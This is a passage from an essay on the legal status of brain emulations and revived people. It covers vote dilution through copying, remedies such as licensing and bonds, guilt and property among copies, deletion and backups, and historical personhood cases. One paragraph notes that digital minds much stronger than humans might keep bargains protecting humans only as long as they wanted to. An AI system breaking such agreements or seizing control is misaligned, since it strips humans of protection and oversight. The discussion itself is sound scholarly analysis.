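In *A Computational Systems Framework for AI-Mediated Identity and Human Continuity*, Saumya Pratibha Tirkey (2026) proposes a framework meant to cover everything that carries a person's identity forward. Tirkey observes that the law ties personhood to biological existence and has few ways to deal with identities that persist in digital form. The framework's five principles concern the continuity of a person's identity, the accuracy and control of information about her, her advance consent, her dignity, and responsibility for what algorithms do.

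Several of these would help Joan. Consent in advance could let her decide in 2031 whether anyone may emulate her, and what should happen if the emulation is badly damaged. Control over information could stop the firm from selling her scans. Responsibility for algorithms would make a human or company answerable for what the persona told her great-grandchildren.

The framework is less useful for deciding who is a person. Tirkey distinguishes human legal personhood from AI systems, while allowing that computational "representations" of a human identity may keep some social, economic and legal significance. The term fits the persona well, since it is a representation of Joan. But the emulation claims to be a person, and calling it a representation assumes that the claim is false. An official would still need a way to tell the persona from the emulation, because both carry information about Joan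 into 2120.

Continuity is also the wrong basis for basic rights. A newborn baby is a natural person without continuing anyone's earlier life, and an emulation that had lost every trace of Joan could still be a moral person. Continuity is better suited to deciding which of Joan's old ties a claimant inherits, although more than one claimant could be continuous with her.

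## How to count copies

The technicians in case B could start a second emulation from Joan's files within minutes. If the law made the first one a natural person, every copy would have the same claim to that status, because it would have the same kind of mind. Kent expects that scanning a brain will cost far more than copying the resulting software. A society with emulations might therefore contain many copies of a few people, and copies of the same person would tend to vote alike, at least at first.

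Giving every adult one vote and a share of public support works partly because it takes about eighteen years to produce a new adult.

### A town with one fast-growing family

Take an invented town with 10,000 biological voters and a fund that pays out $100 million a year in equal shares, or about $10,000 for each resident. One emulation moves in. Every month it copies itself, and so does each of its copies, so after n months there are 2^n emulations. After 13 months the humans still outnumber them by 10,000 to 8,192. A month later there are 16,384 emulations, 62% of the electorate, and each resident's yearly payment is

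$100,000,000 / (10,000 + 16,384) ≈ $3,790.

The emulations can now also outvote the humans on how to share the fund.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that the trouble comes from principles most people already accept: political equality, equal access to welfare payments, and the freedom to reproduce. If digital minds have as strong a claim to a basic income as humans, an equal payment will fall towards the cost of running a digital mind, which is probably far less than a human needs. Suppose an emulation in the town costs $500 a year to run. The payments alone would cover the upkeep of new copies until the town had 200,000 residents, some time in the eighteenth month. Everyone would then be getting $500, enough to run an emulation but not to support a human. Sharing the money according to the good it does would be worse for the humans, because the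 amount that supports a human for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

The humans would probably need the fund more than before. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is offered a free copy of herself. She might agree if she expected the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. Even if only a few lawyers reasoned this way, they would keep copying themselves until legal wages fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. This would change the town's electorate even if none of them wanted power.

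The town could favour humans, as states favour their own citizens over foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom advise anyone tempted by this to look first at how similar arguments were used to oppress other groups. They say some digital minds may differ so much from humans that different treatment is fair, but that this reasoning does not apply to brain emulations. Favouring those with the closest ties to the community does not help either, since an emulation who works at the local clinic has closer ties to the town than a human stranger does.

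One proposal is to ask what rules we would accept for humans with the same powers as emulated people. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how often they did it. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop whoever could afford the most clones from winning elections. A rule that passes this test is compatible with equal moral status because it would apply to anyone who copied themselves.

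### Five remedies

The table shows what each remedy would do in the town. It assumes that the emulations would still reach 16,384 under every remedy except licensing, which is meant to prevent that.

| Remedy | Votes held by the emulations | Does copying buy power? |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per original | 1 between them | No |
| Votes divided among copies | 1/16,384 each | No |
| Waiting period of 18 years | 1 at first, 16,384 about 19 years after the first copying | Yes, for the patient |
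| Licensed copying | 1 for each lawful emulation | Only as far as the licences allow |
| Duty to endow each copy | 16,384 | Yes, for the rich |

**One vote per original** suits copies that have only just been made. Hanson suggested in 1994 that a large family of copies could easily find someone to represent it in a legislature. But after thirty years, two emulations of Joan might have different jobs, friends and politics, and identical twins get a vote each. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, a digital mind who cannot influence the laws and economic rules she lives under. Since her mind is much like an ordinary adult's, she seems to have a similar interest in having a say in them. An emulated person whose only say is a vote shared with 16,383 others is hardly better off than Emma.

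**Dividing the vote** among copies at least lets them vote differently from one another. Shulman and Bostrom mention it as one possible adjustment. It is easiest to defend when someone chose to be copied, because every copy remembers making that choice. It is dangerous when someone else can make the copies, because if Joan's emulation campaigned against the firm that runs it, the firm could make 999 copies without permission and cut the emulation's vote to a thousandth.

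**A waiting period** treats copies like children and gives them time to grow apart. But children have to wait because they are not yet able to judge, which isn't true of a copy of a 72-year-old. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count calendar years or years of experience, since an emulation running at eighteen times human speed has eighteen years of experience in one calendar year.

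**Licensed copying** puts the burden on people who want to make copies, and everyone who already lawfully exists keeps a full vote. It limits reproductive freedom, though probably no more than humans would have to accept if they had baby machines. Enforcement is harder, because a firm can secretly make a copy on its own computer. Bostrom and Shulman accept that governments would have to monitor private machines. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that searches everything, reports whether it found a crime, and discards its memory of the search.

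**A duty to endow each copy** protects the fund but does little to protect elections. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that would-be parents might post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. At 3% interest, a bond that paid $500 a year forever would cost about $16,667. The first emulation would need 10,000 copies to outvote the humans. Their bonds would cost about $167 million in total, and the new majority would control a fund that pays out $100 million a year.

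The best arrangement for the town is a licence combined with a bond, so that every lawful copy has a full vote and an income that doesn't come from its neighbours. An unlicensed copy has done nothing wrong by existing, so it should have the same protection from deletion as anyone else, paid for by its maker, and perhaps a fraction of a vote that grows to a full one over eighteen years. A patient offender would still gain from copying illegally, so the penalties would need to be heavy. None of these rules justifies withholding the vote from a lone emulation because somebody might copy it. In case B, Joan's emulation adds one voter, just as the revived woman does in case A.

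One objection to Bostrom and Shulman's propositions is that they treat digital minds too much like bigger or smaller humans. Ideas such as consent and free speech developed among creatures that evolved to hate being coerced. A program built to campaign for a politician might need to post online as much as a person needs to breathe. After the election, the real problem would be that its makers had given it a desire nobody wanted satisfied, which a debate about its freedom of speech would miss. This is a good objection about invented minds, but it is weaker in case B, where the emulation wants roughly what Joan wanted.

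The same reply argues that humans keep bargains partly because they evolved among rough equals, and that they have treated weaker species badly. If digital minds became much stronger than humans, they might keep a bargain that protected humans only as long as they wanted to. This risk does apply to the town. Shulman and Bostrom hope for a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold such protections, but nobody designs what an emulation wants, so the town could only be selective about which emulations it admitted and which it allowed to copy themselves. It would have to pass its licensing law before the fourteenth month, and the emulations could repeal the law if they became a majority.

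### Hanson's forecast

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) tries to predict how a society of copied emulations, or "ems", would live. He expects most paid work to go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one human. Ems would trust their clans more than people now trust their families. Clans would borrow money, bargain over wages, take part in politics and answer for their members' debts. He thinks one vote for each em would work badly. Weighting votes by how fast each em runs might be feasible, but it would require intrusive monitoring and let the rich buy influence by renting faster hardware. He doubts that governments could restrict copying without strong worldwide coordination and surveillance.

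Hanson presents this as speculation. According to Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. He assumes fierce competition and little regulation because these make the consequences easier to work out, and he aims to describe the result without recommending it. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulation arrives. Progress since the book came out in 2016 has made that very unlikely, which weakens the case for expecting millions of ems to be copied to fill jobs. People might still copy themselves for votes, company or a longer life.

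### Which copies answer for a crime

Suppose Joan's emulation commits a fraud in 2121 and makes nine copies of itself in 2122. All ten remember the fraud. Sandberg, speaking to Live Science, asked whether every copy would be legally guilty of what happened before the copying. Punishing only the one that existed in 2121 requires records showing which one it is, and the ten may have swapped machines. Punishing nobody would let any emulated criminal escape punishment by copying itself. Sentencing each to ten years would mean a hundred years of prison for one fraud.

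A reader commenting on *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* suggests dividing the punishment among the copies, provided that the expected total exceeds what the criminal stood to gain. If the fraud brought in $100,000 and the police caught half of all fraudsters, a fine would have to exceed $200,000 to deter it, or just over $20,000 for each of ten copies. As the reader recognises, this works only on someone who cares about all her copies. A fraudster who cared only about the copy that would keep the money would risk a fine of just over $20,000 for a gain of $100,000. The court should therefore take back the money first, wherever it is, and then divide the fine.

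A crime committed after the split is simpler in principle. If one copy burgles a house while another is at work, only the burglar is guilty, as with twins, but the victim may be unable to tell which copy did it. In a 1994 essay, Hanson describes it as workable, "though perhaps not optimal", to hold all copies responsible for what any one of them does, and adds that families of copies could insure themselves against fines. This is a reasonable way to compensate victims, but it would be unjust to imprison one copy for another's crime. Bostrom and Shulman warn that personal punishment will not deter groups whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves. The law might have to frustrate the group's aims instead, or punish whoever created it.

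Backups also make it harder to assign blame. Suppose that Shriya, Schwitzgebel's restored robot, had committed a crime in July, after her last backup in March. The restored Shriya could point out that if someone had installed her in a second body in March, nobody would blame her for what the other Shriya did in July. The only difference is that she was installed later. Her argument about what she deserves is hard to fault. But if it always succeeded, anyone who saw restoration as survival could commit a crime, destroy herself and come back innocent, which is why the reader wants the restored Shriya punished.

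Courts can close part of this loophole without punishing the innocent. If Shriya planned the crime in March, the restored Shriya remembers the plan, and a court can hold her responsible for joining in it. If she thought of it only in July, the restored Shriya never intended the crime, and the only reason to punish her is deterrence. Making her give up the proceeds would remove most of the motive for crimes committed for money.

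Courts might find out when the plan began by questioning an older copy. *Rules*, a chapter of Hanson's book, suggests using copies archived just before an event to establish what someone knew and intended. This would be powerful evidence, but the court would have to wake a person to question her about a crime she had not committed when she was archived. Afterwards she would have as good a claim to go on living as any other witness.

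### Who owns what

In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer who is copied keeps her painting, her job and her spouse, and the copy starts with none of them. This rule is clear and removes any temptation to copy someone to get her property. But it requires a living original, and in case B Joan is dead. If the firm starts two emulations from her files on the same morning, neither has a better claim to the money she set aside for her revival.

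Equal shares seem fair for those two, but not for an unlimited number of later copies. Suppose the fund holds $600,000 and the firm starts ten more emulations, each bound by contract to hand over its money. If all twelve had equal shares, the firm would collect $500,000. The law should therefore fix the shares when the first emulations start, and require whoever makes a later copy to provide for it. Sandberg also asks whether inactive backups should have a share. They have no expenses, and anyone can make a thousand of them, so it is better to give them nothing until somebody wakes them, and to make that person provide for them.

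A new copy might also start with debts. Hanson thinks a copy could find life worth living even if it had to repay a loan for its own hardware, and it would remember agreeing to the loan. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant person could agree to poor terms and then copy herself into an enormous exploited workforce, so consent alone is not enough protection. A legal limit on a copy's starting debt would help, much as bankruptcy law protects people whose earlier selves borrowed too much.

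### Deleting one of two

Suppose the firm starts a second emulation at nine and deletes it at ten, while the first keeps running. Only the second emulation's memories of that hour are lost. Aaronson's rule would treat the deletion as property damage at worst, while Cerullo's branching view would treat it as killing.

The lost hour understates the harm, because the second emulation also loses everything it would have gone on to experience. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, deleting one of two emulations would halve their future experience even if they would have lived identical days. In reality, their days would soon differ. Shulman and Bostrom observe elsewhere that such a being can be psychologically mature but only hours old, with a long potential life ahead, and may have an especially strong claim to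 more time.

Hanson expects ems to see deletion differently. Most of them would be "spurs", copies that do a short task and then end or retire, and they would regard an ending as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. In his 1994 essay, he compares it to being too drunk to recall a party. He also explains that this attitude would spread because people who don't mind losing copies will make more of them. So even if every em came to agree, their agreement would be evidence of which attitudes help people multiply and would not show that deletion is harmless.

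Whether the copy itself wants to stop matters more. If Joan's emulation agrees at breakfast that a copy will do the accounts and be deleted at dinner, the copy remembers agreeing, but it may have changed its mind by then. No court would enforce a human's promise to die that evening. Deleting a copy that wants to go on should count as killing, however many others remain, but if a copy freely chooses to end, that is closer to suicide.

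A firm that can't afford to run all its emulations can slow or pause them instead of deleting them. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. An emulation that costs $500 a year at human speed would cost about 50 cents a year at a thousandth of that speed, and would live through about five weeks in a century. Pausing it would be cheaper still. Slowing and pausing can both be reversed, but the emulation depends on someone being willing to keep the machine safe and speed it up again.

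### What a backup saves

Sandberg told Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which one is destroyed and then restored without its memories since the last backup. These seem to him less bad than ordinary death, which is irreversible. Hanson thinks ems could save a copy every five minutes of their own time, in which case an accident would erase at most five minutes of memory. This reasoning assumes that a restored copy preserves what matters in survival. Someone who thinks no copy is ever the same person would say that the victim still dies, even if the backup consoles the family.

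*Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* works through some practical consequences of restoring a person, Shriya, from a backup. The restored Shriya gets her old possessions back, so her heirs receive nothing. If the earlier Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China, the restored one should perhaps go, although the promise would not bind her if the backup were five years old. Someone who secretly deletes a backup wrongs its owner even if she never needs it, because the deletion exposes her to a risk of permanent death.

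In a fire, rescuers should probably save two ordinary humans before two people with seven-month-old backups, because the humans would lose more by dying. This choice is compatible with all four having equal status. But if hospitals always applied the same rule, people with backups would come last, and Schwitzgebel notes that being irreplaceable would become a privilege. A health service could avoid much of this problem by reserving the rule for emergencies and paying for backups as part of ordinary care.

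Backups can also be used to bring back someone who doesn't want to return. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests considering a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. But an older backup may never have objected. Joan signed up for revival in 2031, and a fresh emulation from her 2035 scan would wake up wanting to live. If the first emulation decided after five years that this existence was unbearable, and asked the firm to delete it and never run the scan again, the two wishes would conflict. The first emulation's wish should normally prevail, provided it is settled and not caused by treatable depression, because only that emulation knows what such a life is like.

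## How excluded classes have gained recognition

Rules about votes, copies and backups matter only once a society has recognised emulated people as persons. No society has yet had to decide whether to do that, but many have had to decide whether to recognise other beings whom the law excluded. Biostasis' *We Shall Overcome*, first published in *Cryonics* magazine in July 2013, surveys court cases about enslaved people, women, fetuses and animals to find lessons for people in cryopreservation. It finds that judges usually avoid saying what makes something a person, even when the outcome seems to depend on it, and that political campaigns have generally achieved more than lawsuits.

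If that is right, anyone who wants the law to recognise Joan's emulation should spend money on lobbying and very little on litigation. But the survey leaves out some important cases, and courts have decided others since 2013.

### Enslaved people

In 1769 a customs officer named Charles Stewart came to England with James Somerset, whom he had bought in America. Somerset escaped two years later. Stewart had him seized and locked up on a ship in the Thames, meaning to sell him in Jamaica. Three people who said they were Somerset's godparents asked for a writ of habeas corpus, a court order that makes a jailer produce a prisoner and justify holding him.

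In *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772), Lord Mansfield of the Court of King's Bench freed Somerset because England had no law that let a master seize a man and ship him abroad for sale. He called slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", meaning law laid down by an authority. Mansfield had been reluctant to rule. He estimated that freeing 14,000 or 15,000 people at £50 a head would cost their owners more than £700,000, and he advised the merchants to apply to Parliament.

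In Somerset v Stewart (1772), Lord Mansfield assumed that Somerset was a person without asking what distinguishes a person from property, so Stewart had to find a law that made Somerset something less. The same approach would help an emulation on a firm's server, because the firm would have to find a law that let it hold a person captive. But the court would first have to assume that the emulation was a person. Free Black people already lived in England in 1772, which made that assumption easier for Mansfield than it would be for a judge today, since no judge has met a free emulation.

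The National Archives' *Dred Scott* describes how Dred Scott and his wife Harriet sued for their freedom after he had lived for years in territory where slavery was illegal. In March 1857 the US Supreme Court held that Scott, though fully able to speak for himself, was not a citizen and so could not sue in a federal court. Chief Justice Roger Taney based this on the intent of the Constitution's drafters, who he said had regarded Black people as "beings of an inferior order".

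Undoing that decision took a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, and then amendments to the Constitution. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. Three years later the Fourteenth made citizens of everyone "born or naturalized" in the United States and subject to its jurisdiction. Biostasis points out that even this text presumes that former slaves are persons rather than declaring it. In Britain, Mansfield's ruling left colonial slavery in place, and Parliament abolished it in most of the empire by statute in 1833.

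### Native Americans

A judge did say what a person is in a case the survey does not mention. In the 1870s the Ponca people left their reservation in Dakota for Indian Territory, in what is now Oklahoma. Standing Bear, one of their chiefs, testified that 158 of the 581 who went there died within about a year. He set off for home with a small group, carrying the bones of his son. Soldiers under General George Crook arrested them on the way, and Standing Bear and 25 others petitioned for habeas corpus.

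In *United States ex rel. Standing Bear v. Crook* (1879), Judge Elmer Dundy of the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Nebraska ruled that Native Americans could seek a writ of habeas corpus. The government's lawyer argued that only citizens could use the writ, but Dundy replied that Congress had written "person", not "citizen". He cited Webster's dictionary, which defined a person as "a living soul; a self-conscious being; a moral agent", and especially a living human being. He thought this broad enough "to include even an Indian". He added that Native Americans had to obey American criminal law, so it would be unjust to stop them from challenging an arrest. The government also objected that no Native American had ever used the writ in a federal court, and Dundy answered that a right does not lapse because nobody has used it.

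Dundy then considered whether the arrest was lawful. He held that Native Americans have a right to leave their tribe, and that in peacetime no civil or military authority may move them across the country, or confine them to a reservation, without their consent. Standing Bear went free, but the ruling did not make him a citizen. In 1884 the Supreme Court held in *Elk v. Wilkins* that a man born into a tribe was not a citizen by birth, even though he had left it. In 1924 Congress granted citizenship to all Native Americans born in the United States.

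### Women

Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St Louis, but the registrar, Reese Happersett, turned her away. She argued that the Fourteenth Amendment had made her a citizen and that citizens could vote. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against her in 1875, in an opinion largely reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *Minor v. Happersett*. The court agreed that women were persons and citizens, but held that neither status carried a right to vote. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that the framers of the original Constitution would have said so expressly if they had meant every citizen to vote. He added that if the law was wrong, others would have to change it, which the Nineteenth Amendment did in 1920.

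In Canada, the dispute was about seats in the Senate. The country's founding statute of 1867 let the Governor-General appoint "qualified persons", and five women from Alberta asked whether that included women. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1928 that it did not, mainly because women could not hold public office under the old common law. The five women appealed to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal.

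The Privy Council reversed the ruling in *Henrietta Muir Edwards and others v The Attorney General of Canada* (1929). Lord Sankey wrote that, to those who asked why "person" should include women, "the obvious answer is why should it not." This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to exclude women. Sankey also noted that the statute's drafters had written "male British subject" in places where they meant only men. He declined to apply ancient customs rigidly to a constitution he called "a living tree".

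This court victory was limited, because the judges said they were deciding who could hold one office, not the rights of women in general. By then, statutes passed since 1916 already let women vote on the same terms as men in every Canadian election except Quebec's provincial ones.

### Companies and a river

Companies did much better in court. Selkälä and Rajavuori, in *Traditions, Myths, and Utopias of Personhood*, describe how people in the nineteenth century stopped seeing a company as a gift from the sovereign with a public purpose and began to see it as a private enterprise. American judges later gave companies many constitutional rights.

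In *On the (in)applicability of corporate rights cases to digital minds*, Cullen O'Keefe (2018) doubts that these cases offer much help to digital minds. He draws on a history by the legal scholar Adam Winkler, who found that judges seldom relied on the idea that a company is itself a person and usually based its rights on those of its members. When the Supreme Court protected corporate political speech in *Citizens United* (2010), it treated a company as an association of citizens who already had freedom of speech. A digital mind is not an association of people with rights, so this reasoning does not extend to it. O'Keefe concludes that making digital minds legal persons for practical reasons is unlikely, on its own, to win them protection for their own sake. He thinks the laws that protect animals are a better guide.

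The analogy with companies fails for Joan's emulation, even though the emulation comes from somebody who had rights. Judges protected companies because living shareholders would otherwise have lost something. Joan is dead unless the emulation is Joan, and if it is, it doesn't need the analogy. Her great-grandchildren could claim a right to keep in touch with the emulation, but that right would belong to them rather than to the emulation.

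New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, to settle a claim that Māori tribes had pursued since the 1870s. The tribes regard the river as an ancestor and an indivisible living whole. Two guardians act for it, one chosen by the Crown and one by the tribes. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman treats such laws as fictions that protect something without empowering it (*From Slaves to Synths*, 2026). Parliament could pass the law without deciding whether a river can feel. It had to satisfy the tribes, who had votes, lawyers and a long-standing grievance, whereas an emulation would have none of these at first.

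### Fetuses and embryos

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973) the US Supreme Court held that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment did not include a fetus. Justice Harry Blackmun declined to say when life begins, because doctors, philosophers and theologians could not agree. But the Court allowed states to protect potential life and to ban most abortions once a fetus could survive outside the womb.

According to Biostasis, this offered some hope for cryonics, because a being that was not a person had gained protection for what it might become. The survey suggests that courts might do the same for people in storage if scientists first revived whole animals with their minds and personalities intact. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), leaving abortion to elected legislatures and taking no position on whether a fetus is a person. States may still protect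 potential life, but the survey's main example of a court drawing such a line is no longer good law.

On 16 February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court went much further than *Roe* had. Someone had wandered into a fertility clinic's storage room, picked up frozen embryos and dropped them, and three couples sued for the wrongful death of their children. The Federalist Society's *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C* reports that the court ruled for the parents by 7 votes to 2. It held that the plain words of the state's Wrongful Death of a Minor Act covered the embryos, and that a pro-life amendment to the state constitution would have settled any doubt. Epstein Becker Green's *In Alabama, Pre-Embryos Are "Extrauterine Children" Under the State's Wrongful Death Statute* dates the Act to 1872. Its drafters cannot have been thinking of frozen embryos, so the reasoning that excluded Dred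 Scott would have excluded the embryos too.

The clinic had warned that such a ruling would make freezing embryos onerous. The Professional Negligence Law Reporter notes that the court left that concern to the legislature. After the ruling, several clinics stopped treating patients. Within three weeks, legislators had given clinics immunity from such claims, without deciding whether an embryo is a child.

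A court had now recognised human life in cold storage, but the ruling would do little for Joan in her tank because a doctor had certified her dead, unlike the embryos. The embryos also gained very little. Goodwin's *Alabama IVF Clinics* (2024) explains that the Act lets parents collect punitive damages for a child's death, so the remedy comes only after the embryo is gone, and it goes to the parents.

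### Elephants

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which is challenging Utah's ban on AI personhood, asked the New York courts to free an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo and send her to a sanctuary. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals refused, with two judges dissenting. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent but held that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". It also warned that a ruling for Happy would have "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", as quoted in the ABA Journal.

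The group tried again in Colorado on behalf of five elderly elephants. Seven biologists gave evidence that elephants are self-aware, understand death and suffer in captivity. The trial judge accepted this evidence as true for the purposes of the case, but the elephants still lost. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the state's habeas statute covers only persons. Like Dundy, the judges consulted dictionaries, but theirs defined a person as a human being. They added that if legislators had wanted to include animals, they would have said so plainly.

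Sankey had put the burden on those who wanted to exclude women, whereas the Colorado court put it on those who wanted to include elephants. An emulation would do well under Sankey's approach but badly under the Colorado court's. That court held that an animal is not a person however sophisticated its mind, so proof of intelligence would not help the emulation, and its lawyer would have to argue that it was human.

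Other courts have given a different reason. A Connecticut court rejected a petition for three elephants partly because elephants cannot bear legal duties. Chesterman reports the usual criticism, that babies and people in comas cannot bear duties either and are still persons. If legal persons must be able to bear duties, Joan's emulation meets that requirement, since it could keep a contract, pay tax and stand trial.

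### Does the survey's finding hold?

| Case | Forum | Argument that prevailed | Result | What makes a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somerset, 1772 | English court | No law allowed his seizure | One man freed | Not discussed |
| Dred Scott, 1857 | US Supreme Court | The drafters did not count Black people as citizens | No right to sue | Not discussed |
| US amendments, 1865 and 1868 | Congress and the states | Slavery must end, and former slaves must be citizens | Freedom and citizenship | Presumed |
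| Minor, 1875 | US Supreme Court | Citizenship does not include the vote | A person, but no vote | Presumed |
| Standing Bear, 1879 | US federal court | "Person" has its ordinary meaning | Group freed | Dictionary definition |
| Canadian Persons case, 1929 | Privy Council | Those who would exclude women must prove their case | Women eligible for the Senate | Not discussed |
| Companies, from 1809 | Mostly US courts | Their members have rights | Many constitutional rights | Seldom needed |
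| Roe, 1973 | US Supreme Court | Text and precedent do not cover a fetus | Not a person, some protection | Declined to say when life begins |
| Whanganui River, 2017 | New Zealand's Parliament | Settlement of a Māori claim | Legal person with guardians | Declared by statute |
| Dobbs, 2022 | US Supreme Court | The Constitution gives no right to abortion | Left to legislatures | No position |
| Happy, 2022 | New York's highest court | The writ protects humans | Refused | Being human |
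| Alabama embryos, 2024 | State supreme court | Plain words of the Act | Children under one statute | Ordinary meaning of "child" |
| Colorado elephants, 2025 | State supreme court | "Person" means a human being | Refused | Being human |

The finding that courts avoid the question fits most of these cases, but not Standing Bear's. It fits the two elephant rulings only in part, because both courts gave an answer but declined to defend it. It would be more accurate to say that judges will take a definition from a dictionary or from species membership, but will not decide a case by examining what a being can do. Even Dundy, whose definition mentioned self-consciousness, did not test anybody for it.

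That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win case B with evidence about consciousness and fidelity, and it means a judge's choice of dictionary could matter more than a neuroscientist's testimony. The Webster's definition that Dundy used would cover a conscious emulation as a self-conscious being and a moral agent, but the definitions used in Colorado probably would not.

The finding about politics holds for the end of slavery, votes for women, citizenship for Native Americans and the river. Companies are the main exception, because legislatures created them but judges gave them most of their constitutional rights. Somerset, Standing Bear and the five Canadian women also won in court. Their cases suggest that a lawsuit can help a few people quickly, while a whole class usually has to wait for legislation, sometimes for decades. People were still enslaved in British colonies 61 years after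 Somerset was freed.

These are famous cases and not a random sample, so counting wins and losses would prove little. Legislatures have also done harm, and several American states have passed statutes denying personhood to AI in advance.

### Recognition can be withdrawn

People have sometimes lost legal status or rights they once held, although Chesterman writes that the circle of legal personality "widens slowly, sometimes reluctantly, but rarely shrinks." Selkälä and Rajavuori explain that in Roman law a human being could lose the status of a person, become property, and later become a person again. The Privy Council's judgment mentions that women apparently voted at Trois-Rivières in Quebec in 1820, and that an 1849 statute barred women from voting throughout the Province of Canada.

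The law has even treated living people as dead. In medieval England, a monk who took his vows suffered "civil death". He could appoint executors beforehand, and his heirs inherited at once. Many places later treated convicts in a similar way. Until 2022, Rhode Island treated prisoners serving life sentences as dead for the purposes of property, marriage and civil rights. Two of them wanted to sue over injuries they had suffered in prison, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it denied them access to the courts.

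Civil death did not remove every legal protection, and killing a monk was still murder. But a civilly dead man could not own anything or sue anyone, which put him in much the same position as the revived woman in case A before a court cancels her death record. The Rhode Island ruling would be a useful precedent for her because the court refused to let a legal fiction of death keep a living person from being heard.

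In a more recent case, people lost their citizenship through no wrongdoing or choice of their own. Juliana Deguis Pierre was born in the Dominican Republic to Haitian parents and had a Dominican birth certificate, but officials refused her application for an identity card. In September 2013 the country's Constitutional Court ruled that she had never been a citizen, because her parents had no legal residence when she was born, and it ordered a search of the birth registers back to 1929. The UN refugee agency estimated that the ruling affected about 200,000 people, mostly of Haitian descent. They were still human beings with basic rights, but without papers many could not work legally, marry or go to university.

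In 2014 the Dominican Republic passed a law that restored nationality to some of the people who had lost it, while others had to register as foreigners in the country where they were born. That year, in a case about people expelled to Haiti, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that the Dominican Republic had violated the right of some of those expelled to recognition as persons before the law.

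An emulation would be vulnerable to the same kind of ruling. Suppose officials had registered Joan's emulation as a person for thirty years, on the understanding that "human being" included emulated humans. A court could decide in 2150 that this understanding had been wrong from the start. The emulation might then lose its bank account, contracts and protection from deletion at once. A legislature could prevent this by providing that nobody recognised as a person can lose that status through a later change of definition.

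Good laws can also fail in practice. Selkälä and Rajavuori describe how municipalities in Sweden and Finland auctioned poor children in their care to whoever would take them for the least public money, and some of the children lived almost as slaves. Finland banned the auctions in 1923, four years after its constitution guaranteed equality, but they continued well into the 1930s. It would be even easier to mistreat an emulation on a private server without anyone noticing.

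### How far the comparisons reach

The revived woman in case A belongs with the civilly dead, so her claim doesn't depend on the arguments made for elephants or rivers. The emulation is harder to classify. Like Happy, it could lose in court simply because it isn't biologically human, but it could speak for itself and would have human relatives.

Being able to speak for themselves helps members of an excluded class gain recognition. Standing Bear's testimony plainly moved Dundy, who wrote that no case in his fifteen years of administering the law had appealed so strongly to his sympathy. An emulation could describe its own situation, instruct a lawyer and answer questions. Elephants need others to speak for them, and the trial judge in Colorado doubted that the Nonhuman Rights Project was better placed to do so than the zoo. But Dred Scott lost even though he could speak for himself. The persona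 in case C can speak too, but judges may stop giving moving pleas much weight once they have heard thousands of them from chatbots.

Relatives can go to court, as Somerset's godparents did, and they can vote. Joan's great-grandchildren might do both, or they might do neither, because they have never met her and may fear losing what they inherited. The opponents in these cases usually had property at stake. Mansfield worried about the slave owners' losses, and the New York court worried about farming and medical research. An emulation's main opponent would be the firm that owns the servers, but its own family could also oppose recognition.

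Biostasis points out that people who are only planning to be preserved have a further advantage, because they can campaign while they are still alive and have full rights. However, there are few of them.

Chesterman objects to any analogy between the emancipation of oppressed humans and the recognition of machines. He calls it "powerful but perilous" because it risks trivialising what human beings won and ignores the difference between feeling and simulating feeling. He cites Neil Richards and William Smart, who use the term "android fallacy" for the mistake of treating a machine as a moral agent because it behaves socially. He thinks states could make AI systems legal persons, but that they need not and at present should not.

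The warning applies fully to the persona in case C, which talks like a woman with a history because engineers trained it on her diaries. Comparing its position to slavery would insult people who were enslaved.

This argument applies only partly to the emulation. Its humanlike manner comes from a working model of a human brain, so the android fallacy does not explain why someone might take it for a person. It is still unclear whether the emulation feels anything, but Chesterman accepts that refusing to recognise artificial beings might resemble past exclusions if they showed lasting consciousness, self-awareness and moral responsibility. His demand that a machine "demonstrably" experience the world is harder to accept, because there is no agreed way to demonstrate this even for an accurate emulation.

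The comparison with slavery has limits even if the emulation is conscious. Slave owners had no honest reason to doubt that the people they owned could suffer, because they saw it every day, and they profited from ignoring it. An official who hesitates over the first emulation has a real scientific question to answer about whether it can suffer. The history of slavery can therefore show how courts and owners behave when recognising someone would be expensive, but not that emulations deserve rights.

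The comparison can also serve as a warning to owners. Chesterman criticises scholars who have suggested modelling the legal position of AI on the Roman *peculium*, property that a slave could trade with but that legally belonged to the master. A firm that gave Joan's emulation an allowance and let it run a small business, but kept ownership of everything, including the emulation, would recreate that arrangement, and this would be slavery if the emulation is a moral person.

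### A petition, a statute or a constitutional amendment

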